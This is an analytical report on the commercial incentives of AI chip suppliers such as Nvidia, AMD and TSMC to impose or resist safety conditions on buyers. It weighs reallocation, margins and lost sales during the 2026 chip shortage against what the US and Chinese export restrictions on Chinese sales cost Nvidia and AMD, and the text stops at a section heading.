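# The commercial incentives of AI chip suppliers to impose or resist safety conditions on their buyers

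## What can a chip supplier ask of its buyers?

AI chips are processors designed for the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. AMD, also American, is its main rival among companies that sell AI chips on the open market, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures both companies' chips. Training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of these chips, so a supplier could in principle hold back a careless developer by refusing to sell to it.

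Here, a *supplier* is a company that designs AI chips or manufactures them for designers. A *buyer* is anyone who obtains the chips, directly or through a server maker. A *safety condition* is a term of sale that requires the buyer to develop or use AI safely, for example by accepting outside testing of its models. Whether such conditions would be profitable for a supplier depends first on who signs a contract with whom and what terms the contract could include, and then on the supplier's revenue, rivals and legal exposure.

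### The path of one chip

Nvidia designs its Blackwell chips, for example, a generation launched in 2024, but has no factory that could make them, so it orders them from TSMC. TSMC is a *foundry*, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, and its contract for them is with Nvidia alone. These orders are very large. Nvidia's commitments to all its suppliers had risen from $279 billion to $390 billion by November 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing.

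Nvidia then sells the chip, often to a company that builds it into a server. This can take a good deal of assembly, since one Blackwell system joins 72 of the AI chips to 36 ordinary processors in a liquid-cooled design. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a disclosure in its annual report for the year to January 2026, lists board makers, distributors, server makers, system integrators, cloud companies and AI model makers as direct customers. One direct customer accounted for 22% of that year's revenue and another for 14%.

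The server maker sells the finished machine to a cloud company, which may be a *hyperscaler* (one of the largest, such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google) or a *neocloud* (a newer company, such as CoreWeave, whose main business is renting out AI chips). The company Nvidia bills is therefore often not the one that will run the chips. Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was $42.3 billion in the same year, and Nvidia estimated that 76% of the data-centre part of this was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

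The path ends at the *frontier lab*, a company that trains the most capable models and usually rents its computing power. OpenAI gets its computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets its from Google and Amazon, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, part of the research institute Epoch AI's running count of who makes and owns AI chips.

A safety condition meant for OpenAI would thus have to appear in three contracts: Nvidia's with the server maker, the server maker's with Microsoft or CoreWeave, and the cloud company's rental agreement with OpenAI. Each company might prefer to leave the clause out, and Nvidia can directly enforce only its own contract with the server maker. The condition would have to pass through fewer contracts when Nvidia sells directly to a cloud company or a model maker, as it sometimes does.

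According to Epoch AI, Google designs its own AI chip, the TPU, with help from the chip company Broadcom, and Amazon designs its Trainium chip with help from firms such as Marvell and Alchip. In both cases the chip designer is also the cloud company, and Google also contains a frontier lab, Google DeepMind. Only the foundry or the design partner could therefore impose safety conditions as terms of sale. This is starting to change, though. Epoch AI (2026) noted in April that Broadcom planned to start selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic.

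### Who holds how much of the market

Estimates of Nvidia's share vary widely. Koh (2026), in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*, cites industry estimates of around 80% of high-end data-centre chips. *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, gives about 90% of AI chips, and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) gives about three-fifths of AI computing power.

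Much of the disagreement is probably about whether to count custom chips. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025 in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could in theory do the same amount of 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million, or 65.5% of the total. Google's TPUs came to 976,000 (about 22%), AMD's chips to 226,000 and Amazon's to 221,000 (about 5% each), and those of the Chinese company Huawei to 132,000 (3%). Without Google and Amazon, which then made chips mainly for their own data centres, Nvidia's share is 89%. Nvidia therefore has much less power over buyers who can design their own chips than over those who cannot, for whom it is close to a monopoly supplier.

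These numbers are all approximate. Most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which uses the same unit, could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so AMD's lead over Amazon is too small to be meaningful.

TSMC's position is stronger still. It took a record 72.5% of the world foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Those figures cover all foundry work, including cheap chips made on old equipment. AI chips need the newest production lines, where TSMC's share must be higher.

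By a rough estimate, TSMC earned at least 83% of the revenue that it, Samsung's foundry and China's SMIC made that quarter from advanced processes, those of 7 nanometres and finer. *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026) reported total revenue of close to $40.2 billion for TSMC, $3.26 billion for Samsung's foundry and a little over $3 billion for SMIC. *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026) reported that advanced processes brought in 79% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the following quarter. The estimate assumes that the proportion was similar a quarter earlier and, much too generously, that Samsung and SMIC earned all their revenue from advanced processes. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who heard TSMC assert its bargaining power more and more openly on its October earnings call.

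The buyers are concentrated too. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In the quarter that Nvidia reported in November 2026, data centres brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of the data-centre revenue, according to secwatch.observer. The other $47.5 billion came from neoclouds, industry and other enterprises, and had almost tripled in a year. Nvidia could cover most of the world's AI computing power with safety conditions in a handful of contracts, but losing any of those customers would hurt its business.

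### From identity checks to safety conditions

The possible terms of those contracts range in strictness from questions that any careful exporter asks to limits on what a lab may build.

| Term | What the buyer must do | How a supplier could check |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Show who it is and who owns it | Company registers, government lists of barred firms |
| Location | Say where the chips will run, and keep them there | Shipping papers, or a technical check of the chip's position after the sale |
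| End use | Say what the chips are for and who will use them | The buyer's statement, site visits |
| Published safety framework | State in public how it tests its models for dangerous abilities and what it does if it finds them | Reading the document |
| Outside testing | Let an independent body examine its models | The tester's report |
| Incident reports | Disclose cases where a model did harm or nearly did | Little besides the buyer's honesty |
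| Limits on a training run | Stay below an agreed number of linked chips or amount of computation | Cloud usage records, or a limit built into the hardware |

Suppliers already ask buyers who they are, where the chips will go and how they will be used, because the law requires it. *Export controls* are government rules that forbid the sale of certain chips to certain countries or companies, or require a license for it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that the United States applies these controls to advanced AI chips to limit military and surveillance uses by its adversaries. For instance, the rules bar exports of Blackwell chips and the newer Rubin chips to China.

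Under the US Export Administration Regulations, a seller needs a licence to ship a controlled chip to a restricted country or to a firm on the government's list of restricted parties. It also breaks the law if it ships a chip while knowing, or having reason to know, that the chip is bound for a forbidden user or use. Suppliers therefore practise *buyer screening*, which means checking who a buyer is and what it will do with the chips, and refusing to sell to those that fail. Nvidia, for example, keeps a list of approved buyers. The checks may well tighten, since Koh reports that experts expect stricter ones on data-centre operators in South-east Asia. Screening works best before the sale, because suppliers have limited knowledge of where their chips go afterwards.

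Export controls provide the best evidence of how suppliers behave when they have to refuse a customer, but that evidence only partly applies to safety conditions. It shows that Nvidia and AMD can screen buyers and still grow. However, a supplier can check a company's nationality and whether it is on a government list when it receives an order, whereas a lab's safety depends on what it does with the chips over several years, and no government publishes a list of unsafe labs. The law also binds both Nvidia and AMD, so neither loses customers to the other by obeying it. A supplier that set its own safety condition could lose customers to a competitor that didn't.

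It is unclear whether any chip supplier has ever imposed safety conditions on its buyers, because chip contracts are mostly confidential. Two of Nvidia's known practices come close but fall short.

*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes Nvidia's procedure for judging dangerous models, which scores each model from 1 to 5 by its intended use, capabilities and autonomy. A frontier model gets a 5, which calls for a detailed risk assessment and the approval of an independent committee. The hazards to look for include help with cyberattacks and with biological or nuclear weapons. Nvidia evidently has staff who could read a lab's safety framework and judge whether it is serious. But the procedure's stated scope is Nvidia's own models, and the company was not developing any frontier models at the time.

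The other is a restriction on use. Nvidia sells cheaper chips for video games, and some customers have bought them in bulk and linked them together to train AI, which O'Gara and colleagues describe as a breach of Nvidia's terms of service. So a chip supplier has restricted what buyers may do with a product after they have paid for it. The motive is probably commercial, since the rule keeps AI developers buying the expensive data-centre chips. The breaches suggest that a written term only weakly constrains buyers when the supplier can't detect violations.

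### Why chips, and why perhaps not chipmakers

Writers on AI governance still often propose applying rules to *compute*, the field's word for computing power. They compare it with the other inputs to a model, data and algorithms, which anyone can copy and send around the world at almost no cost. A chip is a physical object that only one company can have at a time. Chips can also be counted, and a data centre full of them is hard to hide.

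Rules on AI chips are also appealing because so few companies are involved in making the chips. Nvidia designs them, TSMC manufactures them, and a small number of firms make the machines that chip factories use. Such rules would also barely affect the rest of the electronics industry. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. Frontier developers often order more than 100,000 chips, so a supplier would almost certainly notice them. The argument is strongest for the training of new frontier models. It weakens if better algorithms let developers reach the same abilities with fewer chips, and the rules would do little about models that already exist.

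A supplier could also build its conditions into the chip itself. O'Gara and colleagues discuss chips that report their location, chips that cannot be linked together beyond a set number, and chips that stop working unless someone renews their licence. Most of a supplier's leverage over a particular chip now ends on delivery, and these features would extend it. They would have to withstand tampering by skilled and well-funded attackers, which O'Gara and colleagues treat as an open research problem.

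The chipmaker may not be the right company to do the checking. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving that job to the companies that run the data centres. A cloud company would act as an intermediary between the government and the AI developer, much as a bank does under anti-money-laundering rules. It would secure the models on its machines, keep records, verify what customers are doing and, if necessary, cut them off.

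The argument for regulating AI developers through cloud companies has three parts. First, each cloud company serves many developers, so a regulator has fewer firms to deal with. Second, a cloud company can see how much computing each customer uses, so it can apply conditions only to the few working at the frontier. Third, a cloud company can adjust a customer's access to rented computing, which a supplier can't do with a chip it has sold, so controls on cloud computing can be more precise than export controls on hardware.

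A chipmaker could enforce a limit on training or a promise of outside testing only with help from someone further down the supply chain, because it sees less of how its chips are used than a cloud company does. Heim and colleagues judged that a cloud company could probably tell a large training run from ordinary use, and measure the computation involved, with information it already collects. But even a cloud company could not confirm what data a customer had trained on, or whether the customer had run a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

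The proposal also relied on law. It built on a 2023 executive order, since rescinded, that told the US government to require cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. A chip supplier acting on its own would have no such order to rely on. However, the supplier matters more than this scheme implies when a buyer, such as Meta, runs its own data centres and trains its own models. No independent cloud company stands between such a buyer and its chips, so the sale of the hardware is one of the few points at which an outside firm could set terms.

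A chip supplier can impose safety conditions on its buyers, stay neutral and sell to anyone the law allows, or resist such conditions when others propose them.

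## What does it cost a supplier to turn a buyer away?

A supplier that sets a safety condition will probably lose some orders. How much it loses depends mostly on whether another customer will buy the chips.

### The calculation

If Nvidia refuses to sell a buyer $10 billion of chips, it loses that revenue but saves the direct cost of making the chips, so its loss is the gross profit on the order. Nvidia reported a gross margin (gross profit as a share of revenue) of 74.8% for the quarter to 25 October 2026. At that margin, it would lose $7.48 billion. Salaries and research spending don't change this figure, because Nvidia would pay for them with or without the order.

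A supplier loses less if it sells the refused buyer's chips to other customers, which is called *reallocation*. If Nvidia reallocates 90% of the chips at the same price, it loses only the gross profit on the remaining 10%, or $0.75 billion.

A safety condition should cost less than an outright refusal, since the buyer may accept it. However, the supplier has to pay for checking that the buyer complies, and it may lose later sales if buyers move to rivals. Altogether,

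cost of a condition = q(1 − f)mV + C + S

where q is the chance that the buyer walks away, f is the share of the chips that the supplier reallocates, m is the gross margin, V is the value of the order, C is the cost of checking, and S is the profit on later sales that go to rivals.

In return, the condition may protect the supplier from a large loss, such as a court judgment or a collapse in demand after an AI accident. It may also earn goodwill with governments, which decide where suppliers can sell:

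benefit of a condition = dL + G

Here L is the size of the loss, d is how much the condition reduces the probability of that loss, and G is the value of the goodwill. The supplier gains from the condition if the benefit is greater than the cost. L covers only the supplier's own losses. A dangerous model could do far more harm to other people, but that harm doesn't affect Nvidia's profits unless courts, governments or customers make Nvidia pay for it.

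The table applies the formula to the $10 billion order and a possible loss of $100 billion, with C, S and G set to zero.

| Share of chips reallocated | Cost of refusing outright | Break-even cut in probability | Expected cost of a condition with a 10% chance of rejection | Break-even cut in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $7.48 billion | 7.5 points | $748 million | 0.75 points |
| 50% | $3.74 billion | 3.7 points | $374 million | 0.37 points |
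| 90% | $748 million | 0.75 points | $75 million | 0.07 points |

If Nvidia cannot reallocate any of the refused buyer's chips to other customers, refusal pays only if it cuts the probability of a $100 billion loss by at least 7.5 percentage points. The buyer must therefore have at least a 7.5% chance of causing that loss, which is high for any one customer. If Nvidia can reallocate 90% of the chips, the required chance falls to about one in 130.

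The $100 billion loss is a round number for illustration. If the loss were $10 billion, the thresholds would be ten times higher. A $100 billion loss would exceed Nvidia's net income of $65.3 billion for the October quarter, but investors can lose much more. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reported on 3 December that Nvidia had lost more than $2 trillion in market value since its October peak. In those weeks, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned and returned, and a Senate committee had questioned him about chip smuggling.

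Checking costs little compared with a lost order. A team of 200 reviewers at $500,000 each, for example, would cost $100 million a year, and Nvidia earned that much gross profit every two and a half hours in the October quarter. But $100 million is more than the $75 million in the table's bottom row. When a supplier can resell almost everything and few buyers object, the lost order may be a smaller part of the cost than either C or S.

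The value of d depends on what the refused buyer does next. A lab that Nvidia turns away might rent the same chips from a cloud company. Nvidia would then lose very little money but also do very little to reduce the risk.

### The shortage of late 2026

In a shortage, a supplier that turns a buyer away can easily sell the chips to another customer who is already waiting, at the same price or more. In a glut, everyone who wants chips at the current price already has them, so the supplier has to cut the price or store the chips while newer models make them obsolete.

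Nvidia's chips were very scarce in late 2026. In August its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that customers' forecasts implied revenue would double in the fiscal year to January 2028. She expected growth of only about 70% because Nvidia could not get enough supply, and she thought supply would remain a bottleneck until at least the end of that year (FactSet, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, transcript, 2026). By November Nvidia had raised its growth forecast to about 75% (Kerravala, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, 2026).

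The gap between 75% and 100% roughly indicates the size of the queue. Nvidia's revenue for the last three quarters of the fiscal year to January 2027 will be about $342 billion if its forecast of $130 billion for the final quarter is right. 25% of that is about $85 billion, and the full-year gap would be larger. Waiting buyers could therefore take up a refused $10 billion order more than eight times over.

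This demand is probably somewhat overstated, because buyers in a shortage tend to order more than they need and executives have a reason to tell investors that demand is strong. But Nvidia was raising its prices from early 2027, which it could hardly do if buyers had good alternatives. By then the shortage had lasted at least a year, as Nvidia had announced in November 2025 that cloud companies had sold out of its chips. On the August call, Kress put the cloud companies' own backlog of contracts at more than $2 trillion, and she expected the five largest to raise their capital spending from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027.

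Supply will take years to catch up with demand. Huang said in August that everyone in the supply chain was working flat out (Fortune, 2026). One bottleneck is advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor and its memory into a single unit. Another is the substrate, the layered base that connects this unit to a circuit board. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker, would expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times. Production should start in the second half of 2027, but the full increase is not due until the third quarter of 2028.

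AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, a fast type that sits beside the processor. ABC News, citing S&P Global Market Intelligence, reported that supplies of memory, like packaging and manufacturing capacity, had struggled to keep up with demand. Memory has become so expensive that Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the quarter to January 2027, before settling at 72% to 73% once its price increases take effect. At a margin of 72%, refusing the $10 billion order with no reallocation would cost slightly less, $7.2 billion instead of $7.48 billion.

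### Limits on reallocation

When Kress defended Nvidia's financial support for AI labs on the August call, she said the risk was limited because the hardware "can be redeployed to support other customers". If Nvidia can move chips away from a lab that runs out of money, it can also move them away from one that refuses outside testing. The evidence about the shortage therefore applies fairly well to safety conditions. Still, f might be lower than the length of the queue suggests, for several reasons.

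First, the next buyer needs a data centre with enough power. Kress estimated Nvidia's potential revenue from one gigawatt of Vera Rubin, its 2026 generation, at about $40 billion, so a $10 billion order would need about 250 megawatts. Neoclouds alone expected to add about five gigawatts during 2026, so some of them would probably have room. Much larger orders would be hard to place at short notice, because buyers often have to secure land, power and buildings two or three years ahead.

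The largest labs may be too big to replace. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments come to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia hardware, worth between $300 billion and $480 billion at Kress's figures of $25 billion per gigawatt for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. Nvidia has already delivered some of this, but the rest could take up much of the queue even if spread over several years. So f is probably high for a small lab and much lower for a frontier lab, although frontier labs are the buyers a safety condition would mainly concern.

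The replacement buyers must also accept the safety condition or be customers to whom it doesn't apply. Nvidia's customers outside the hyperscalers include manufacturers, banks and drug companies. Most of them don't train frontier models, so Nvidia could sell them the chips it withheld from another buyer without raising the same safety concern. Neoclouds are less reliable substitutes because they might rent the chips to the lab that Nvidia refused.

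Selling a refused buyer's chips to another customer may only postpone the supplier's loss. If Nvidia gives the chips to the next customer in the queue, the queue gets shorter and the shortage ends a little sooner. Nvidia then has one fewer order to fill. It avoids the loss entirely only if some customers in the queue would otherwise have given up or bought from someone else.

### What happens if demand falls

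Nvidia's $390 billion of commitments to its suppliers would make refusals much more expensive in a slump. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts the total at $540 billion, including commitments to customers. The supplier commitments are more than 13 times Nvidia's product costs in the October quarter, which were roughly $29 billion. Kress told investors that the biggest parts fall in the first three years, and some agreements run to the end of the decade.

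Nvidia made these commitments to get enough parts to grow, and they do it little harm while demand lasts. If demand fell, f would drop towards zero because no other buyers would be waiting for the chips. Nvidia would also have to pay for many of the parts whether or not it sold the chips, so refusing an order would no longer save the production costs, which are normally a quarter of the order's value. Refusing a $10 billion order could then cost up to the full $10 billion. At that cost, refusing would be worthwhile only if it cut the probability of a $100 billion loss by at least 10 percentage points, about 13 times the threshold for a shortage in which Nvidia reallocates 90% of the chips.

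Nvidia might recover some of this by renegotiating with its suppliers or keeping the parts for later. But parts and finished chips lose value quickly when a company releases new products every year. Nvidia plans to follow Vera Rubin with Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and a generation called Feynman in 2028.

A condition that cost Nvidia almost nothing in 2026 could therefore become very expensive a few years later, and Nvidia would be under pressure to drop it when it most needed the sales. Nvidia could guard against this by putting conditions into long contracts while chips are scarce. Amazon's cloud business, for example, agreed in August 2026 to deploy 2 million more Nvidia chips by mid-2028. A safety condition in a contract like that could outlast the shortage if Nvidia was willing to enforce it.

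### Sales lost to rivals

The loss of later business, S, is the hardest part of the cost to estimate and could easily be the largest. Suppose a buyer that normally spends $10 billion a year with Nvidia dislikes a condition and moves half of its purchases to a rival for four years. At Nvidia's October gross margin, the company would lose about $15 billion of gross profit, twice what it would have earned on the original order. It could sell some of those chips to other buyers while the shortage lasted, but not afterwards.

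Switching costs keep S down. Developers have been building on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for programming its chips, for almost two decades. A buyer that moves to another supplier has to adapt and retest a lot of code. Kerravala argues that Nvidia's advantage has always been the systems, software and supply chain around the chip, rather than the chip itself. Staying with Nvidia is also fairly easy, since hyperscalers had Vera Rubin in production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took.

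Nvidia increasingly sells complete racks rather than separate chips. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, notes that performance depends more and more on networking, memory, power, cooling and software as well as the processor. A buyer that wants to leave Nvidia may have to redesign much of its data centre.

The largest buyers are the least locked in, because they can afford to design their own chips, as Google and Amazon do. On the August call, an analyst pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were also designing chips, and that OpenAI had claimed its chip, Jalapeño, was better than Blackwell. Huang replied that many custom chips only do inference (running a finished model), and only for one cloud or service. Nvidia's chips can also train models, and they are available in every major cloud. Huang is right that this makes them hard to replace completely,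 but a lab could still move a large part of its work to its own chips. The companies that safety conditions would affect most are therefore among those best able to avoid them.

However, much of this switching would happen without any safety condition. At a gross margin of 75%, Nvidia charges about four dollars for every dollar it spends making its products, so large buyers already have a strong reason to design their own. S should include only the sales that Nvidia loses because of the condition. Custom chips have not replaced Nvidia's so far, as the large commitments from Amazon and OpenAI show. Custom chips also need advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, so the shortage limits how quickly buyers can move to them.

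Export controls are a poor guide to the size of S because they apply to AMD as well as Nvidia, whereas an American lab that rejected a safety condition from Nvidia could buy from AMD instead.

### The terms for AMD

AMD is the main *second source* for AI chips, an alternative supplier that lets buyers avoid depending on one company. This makes it less able to set conditions on them.

| | Nvidia | AMD |
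|---|---|---|
| Chance the buyer walks away (q) | Low, except for buyers with their own chips | Higher, since most buyers can use Nvidia's chips |
| Share reallocated (f) | High in a shortage | Probably high in a shortage, but fewer buyers have software ready for its chips |
| Gross margin (m) | 74.8% | Lower |
| Cost of checking (C) | Tiny relative to profit | Similar in dollars, so a larger share of profit |
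| Later sales lost (S) | Mainly to custom chips | To Nvidia and to custom chips |
| Possible loss (L) | Larger, since it has more sales to lose | Smaller |

AMD has a lower gross margin than Nvidia, so it loses less profit on each dollar of sales it refuses. At a margin of 50%, for example, AMD would lose $5 billion by refusing a $10 billion order if it couldn't sell any of the chips to other buyers, and $0.5 billion if it could sell 90% of them. But Nvidia shipped about 13 times as much AI computing power as AMD in the last quarter of 2025, so an order of that size would matter much more to AMD.

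Losing a customer is also a bigger risk for AMD than for Nvidia. A lab that has adapted its software to AMD's chips can usually still use Nvidia's, so it can switch back easily once Nvidia has chips to spare. Winning such a customer from Nvidia takes years of work on software. If Nvidia refused a large lab, AMD would have a rare chance to gain a customer that would otherwise have stayed with Nvidia because of CUDA.

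## What did losing Chinese sales cost Nvidia and AMD?

Nvidia and AMD have lost most of the large Chinese market for AI chips. Since 2022 the US government has limited which AI chips they can sell there, and since 2025 the Chinese government has held back purchases of chips that the US allows. The companies' accounts include actual figures for lost sales, the resale of unwanted chips and business that goes to rivals, all of which a supplier would need to estimate before refusing a buyer.

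### Four years of changing rules

According to Nvidia's quarterly report of August 2026, the first controls came in August 2022, when the US government began to require licences for sales to China of the A100 and H100, then Nvidia's best AI chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, whose slower links between chips kept them outside the rules. In October 2023 the government extended the rules to cover these chips, and Nvidia designed the H20. The H20 has much less computing power than the H100 but can move data to and from its memory quickly, which makes it good at running trained models.

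In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock it could no longer sell and parts it had agreed to buy. It had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter. It estimated that it lost $2.5 billion of sales in the rest of the quarter and would lose about $8 billion in the next one.

The new requirement also covered the MI308, the less powerful chip AMD made for China. AMD took a charge of about $800 million and expected to lose about $1.5 billion of revenue over 2025. Nvidia's charge was far larger in dollars, but each company's charge equaled about 10% of its revenue for one quarter.

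In August 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let both companies sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers in return for 15% of the proceeds. Later that month, Kress told investors that the government had not yet published a regulation to that effect (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October 2025 if the political problems were resolved. It sold only about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's earnings call. The Chinese government had restricted purchases. When Nvidia filed its annual report in early 2026, its revenue under these licences had reached only about $60 million, 15% of which would have been about $9 million.

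In December 2025, Trump announced a second arrangement, under which Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, and the United States would receive 25%. ABC News reports that a rule issued in January 2026 let officials consider licences for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case. The government collects its 25% as an import tariff, because the licences require the chips to pass through the United States for inspection on their way from Taiwan to China. Nvidia has been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers.

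Sales were again slow to start. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. On 17 November Kress, then interim chief executive, announced that the shipments had stopped.

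### Did Nvidia choose to stop?

Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). No public order from either government explains it.

The US government had issued new export rules the day before. According to *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the rules require licences for some overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and for certain chips bound for Brazil and four South-east Asian countries. As described, they would not stop Nvidia from shipping an H200 to a Chinese company that already had approval.

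Nvidia's earlier behaviour is also evidence against a secret order. When the government imposed the H20 requirement in April 2025, Nvidia told investors where it came from. Nvidia mentioned nothing similar in November 2026. Some US officials had wanted more sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 licences faster.

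Nvidia had several reasons of its own to stop selling H200s to China. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing would not allow large-scale imports. As a result, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne. Huang had resigned the week before, amid questions about the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. The day it stopped sales, Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

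Nvidia therefore probably chose to stop, under pressure from both governments, though outsiders can't be sure because a private request from Washington would look the same to them. The decision may not last, because Huang has since returned as chief executive, and in April he had called conceding the Chinese market a disservice to the United States.

If Nvidia did choose to stop, this is the closest known case of a chip supplier refusing sales that its own government allowed. The refusal would have cost Nvidia little relative to its total profit. At its average gross margin, $2.4 billion of sales would bring in about $1.8 billion of gross profit. A 25% tariff on the full price would take $0.6 billion of this, leaving $1.2 billion, or about 1.4% of Nvidia's gross profit for the quarter.

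Nvidia might even earn more by stopping its licensed sales to China. On the same assumptions, it makes about $75 of gross profit on every $100 of sales elsewhere, but only $50 on every $100 of licensed sales to China. It would earn more if it could use the factory capacity and memory to make chips that other customers were waiting for. The H200s it has already made are harder to sell elsewhere, since most buyers with a choice now want newer chips.

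### How much of Nvidia's revenue came from China

A common figure for China's share of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year to January 2025 is 13%. This is the $17.1 billion of Chinese revenue listed in Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*, divided by total revenue of $130.5 billion. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) explains that Nvidia now assigns revenue to the country where the direct customer has its headquarters. This change raises China's figure for the same year to $25.0 billion, or 19%. The extra $7.9 billion probably came mostly from Chinese companies that bought through other places, such as Singapore.

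The annual figures below use the new method and come from Nvidia's annual report.

| Period | Revenue from China | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9% |
| Quarter to October 2026, licensed Hopper chips only | $2.4 billion | 2% |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others. The annual figures cover all of Nvidia's products, including video game chips, most of which it can still sell in China. They also include all purchases by server makers headquartered in China, even if the finished machines go abroad. Nvidia's total Chinese revenue in the October quarter was therefore probably well above $2.4 billion.

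Nvidia's Chinese revenue grew under the early controls because Chinese companies bought large numbers of the less powerful chips that were still allowed. Measured by the old method, it rose from $5.8 billion in the year to January 2023 to $17.1 billion two years later. It fell only after April 2025, when the US government restricted the H20 as well.

Nvidia's growth elsewhere was much larger than its loss in China. Between the years ending in January 2025 and January 2026, its Chinese revenue fell by $5.4 billion while its revenue from all other customers rose by $90.8 billion, about 17 times as much. Quarterly revenue doubled from $57.0 billion to $115.8 billion in the year to October 2026. In August, Nvidia had forecast $108 billion for the October quarter, a figure that assumed no sales of data-centre processors to China. It would have beaten this forecast by more than $5 billion even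 without the $2.4 billion from Hopper chips.

AMD's revenue grew too. *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y* (Blackwood, 2026) puts the company's data-centre revenue for the quarter at $8.5 billion.

Losing Chinese sales may still have slowed Nvidia's growth, which came from the AI boom. A supplier that lost a fifth of its revenue in an ordinary year would have had far less growth to offset the loss.

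### Stock made for one market

Nvidia's gross margin was 60.5% in the quarter to April 2025 and would have been about 71% without the H20 charge. A year later it was 74.9%, as Nvidia reported in May 2026.

The charge was so large because few customers outside China wanted the H20. Nvidia had designed it for buyers who could not legally get anything better, so customers with access to better chips had little reason to buy it. For finished H20s, f in the earlier calculation (the share of refused chips that the supplier can sell to others) was therefore close to zero.

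Nvidia at first warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion, but it reused some of the materials. It also sold some H20 stock outside China, which brought a benefit of $180 million in the following quarter, according to Fortune. AMD eventually recovered a larger share of its loss. After receiving licences, it sold about $390 million of MI308s to China in the last quarter of 2025 and reversed about $360 million of its original charge.

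Nvidia took a smaller charge of $0.4 billion on the H200 in the first half of 2026, when Beijing held back purchases. Nvidia's licences covered only small amounts, which limited the loss. The H200 is also a standard product that Nvidia sells in other countries, so the company probably had more ways to use the stock than it did with the H20.

By Nvidia's own estimates, it missed $10.5 billion in sales over two quarters, or about 10% of what it would otherwise have sold. Adding the H20 charge to this figure would count part of the loss twice. If Nvidia had sold the chips, it would have earned their price minus the cost of making them. Instead it earned nothing and still bore the cost, so it was worse off by the full price of the chips. The charge is the part of that price that Nvidia had already spent or promised to its suppliers.

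A safety condition would rarely leave a supplier with stock like this, because frontier labs use the same chips as everyone else. The exception would be a condition built into the chip, such as a limit on how many chips a buyer can link together. If Nvidia made a special version for certain labs and they refused it, other customers might not want it.

Even talk of mandatory features for AI chips can reduce demand. After members of the US Congress proposed them, the Chinese government publicly questioned whether Nvidia's H20 had hidden vulnerabilities. Nvidia denied that it did but reported that the questions had discouraged customers.

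### Sales that never happened

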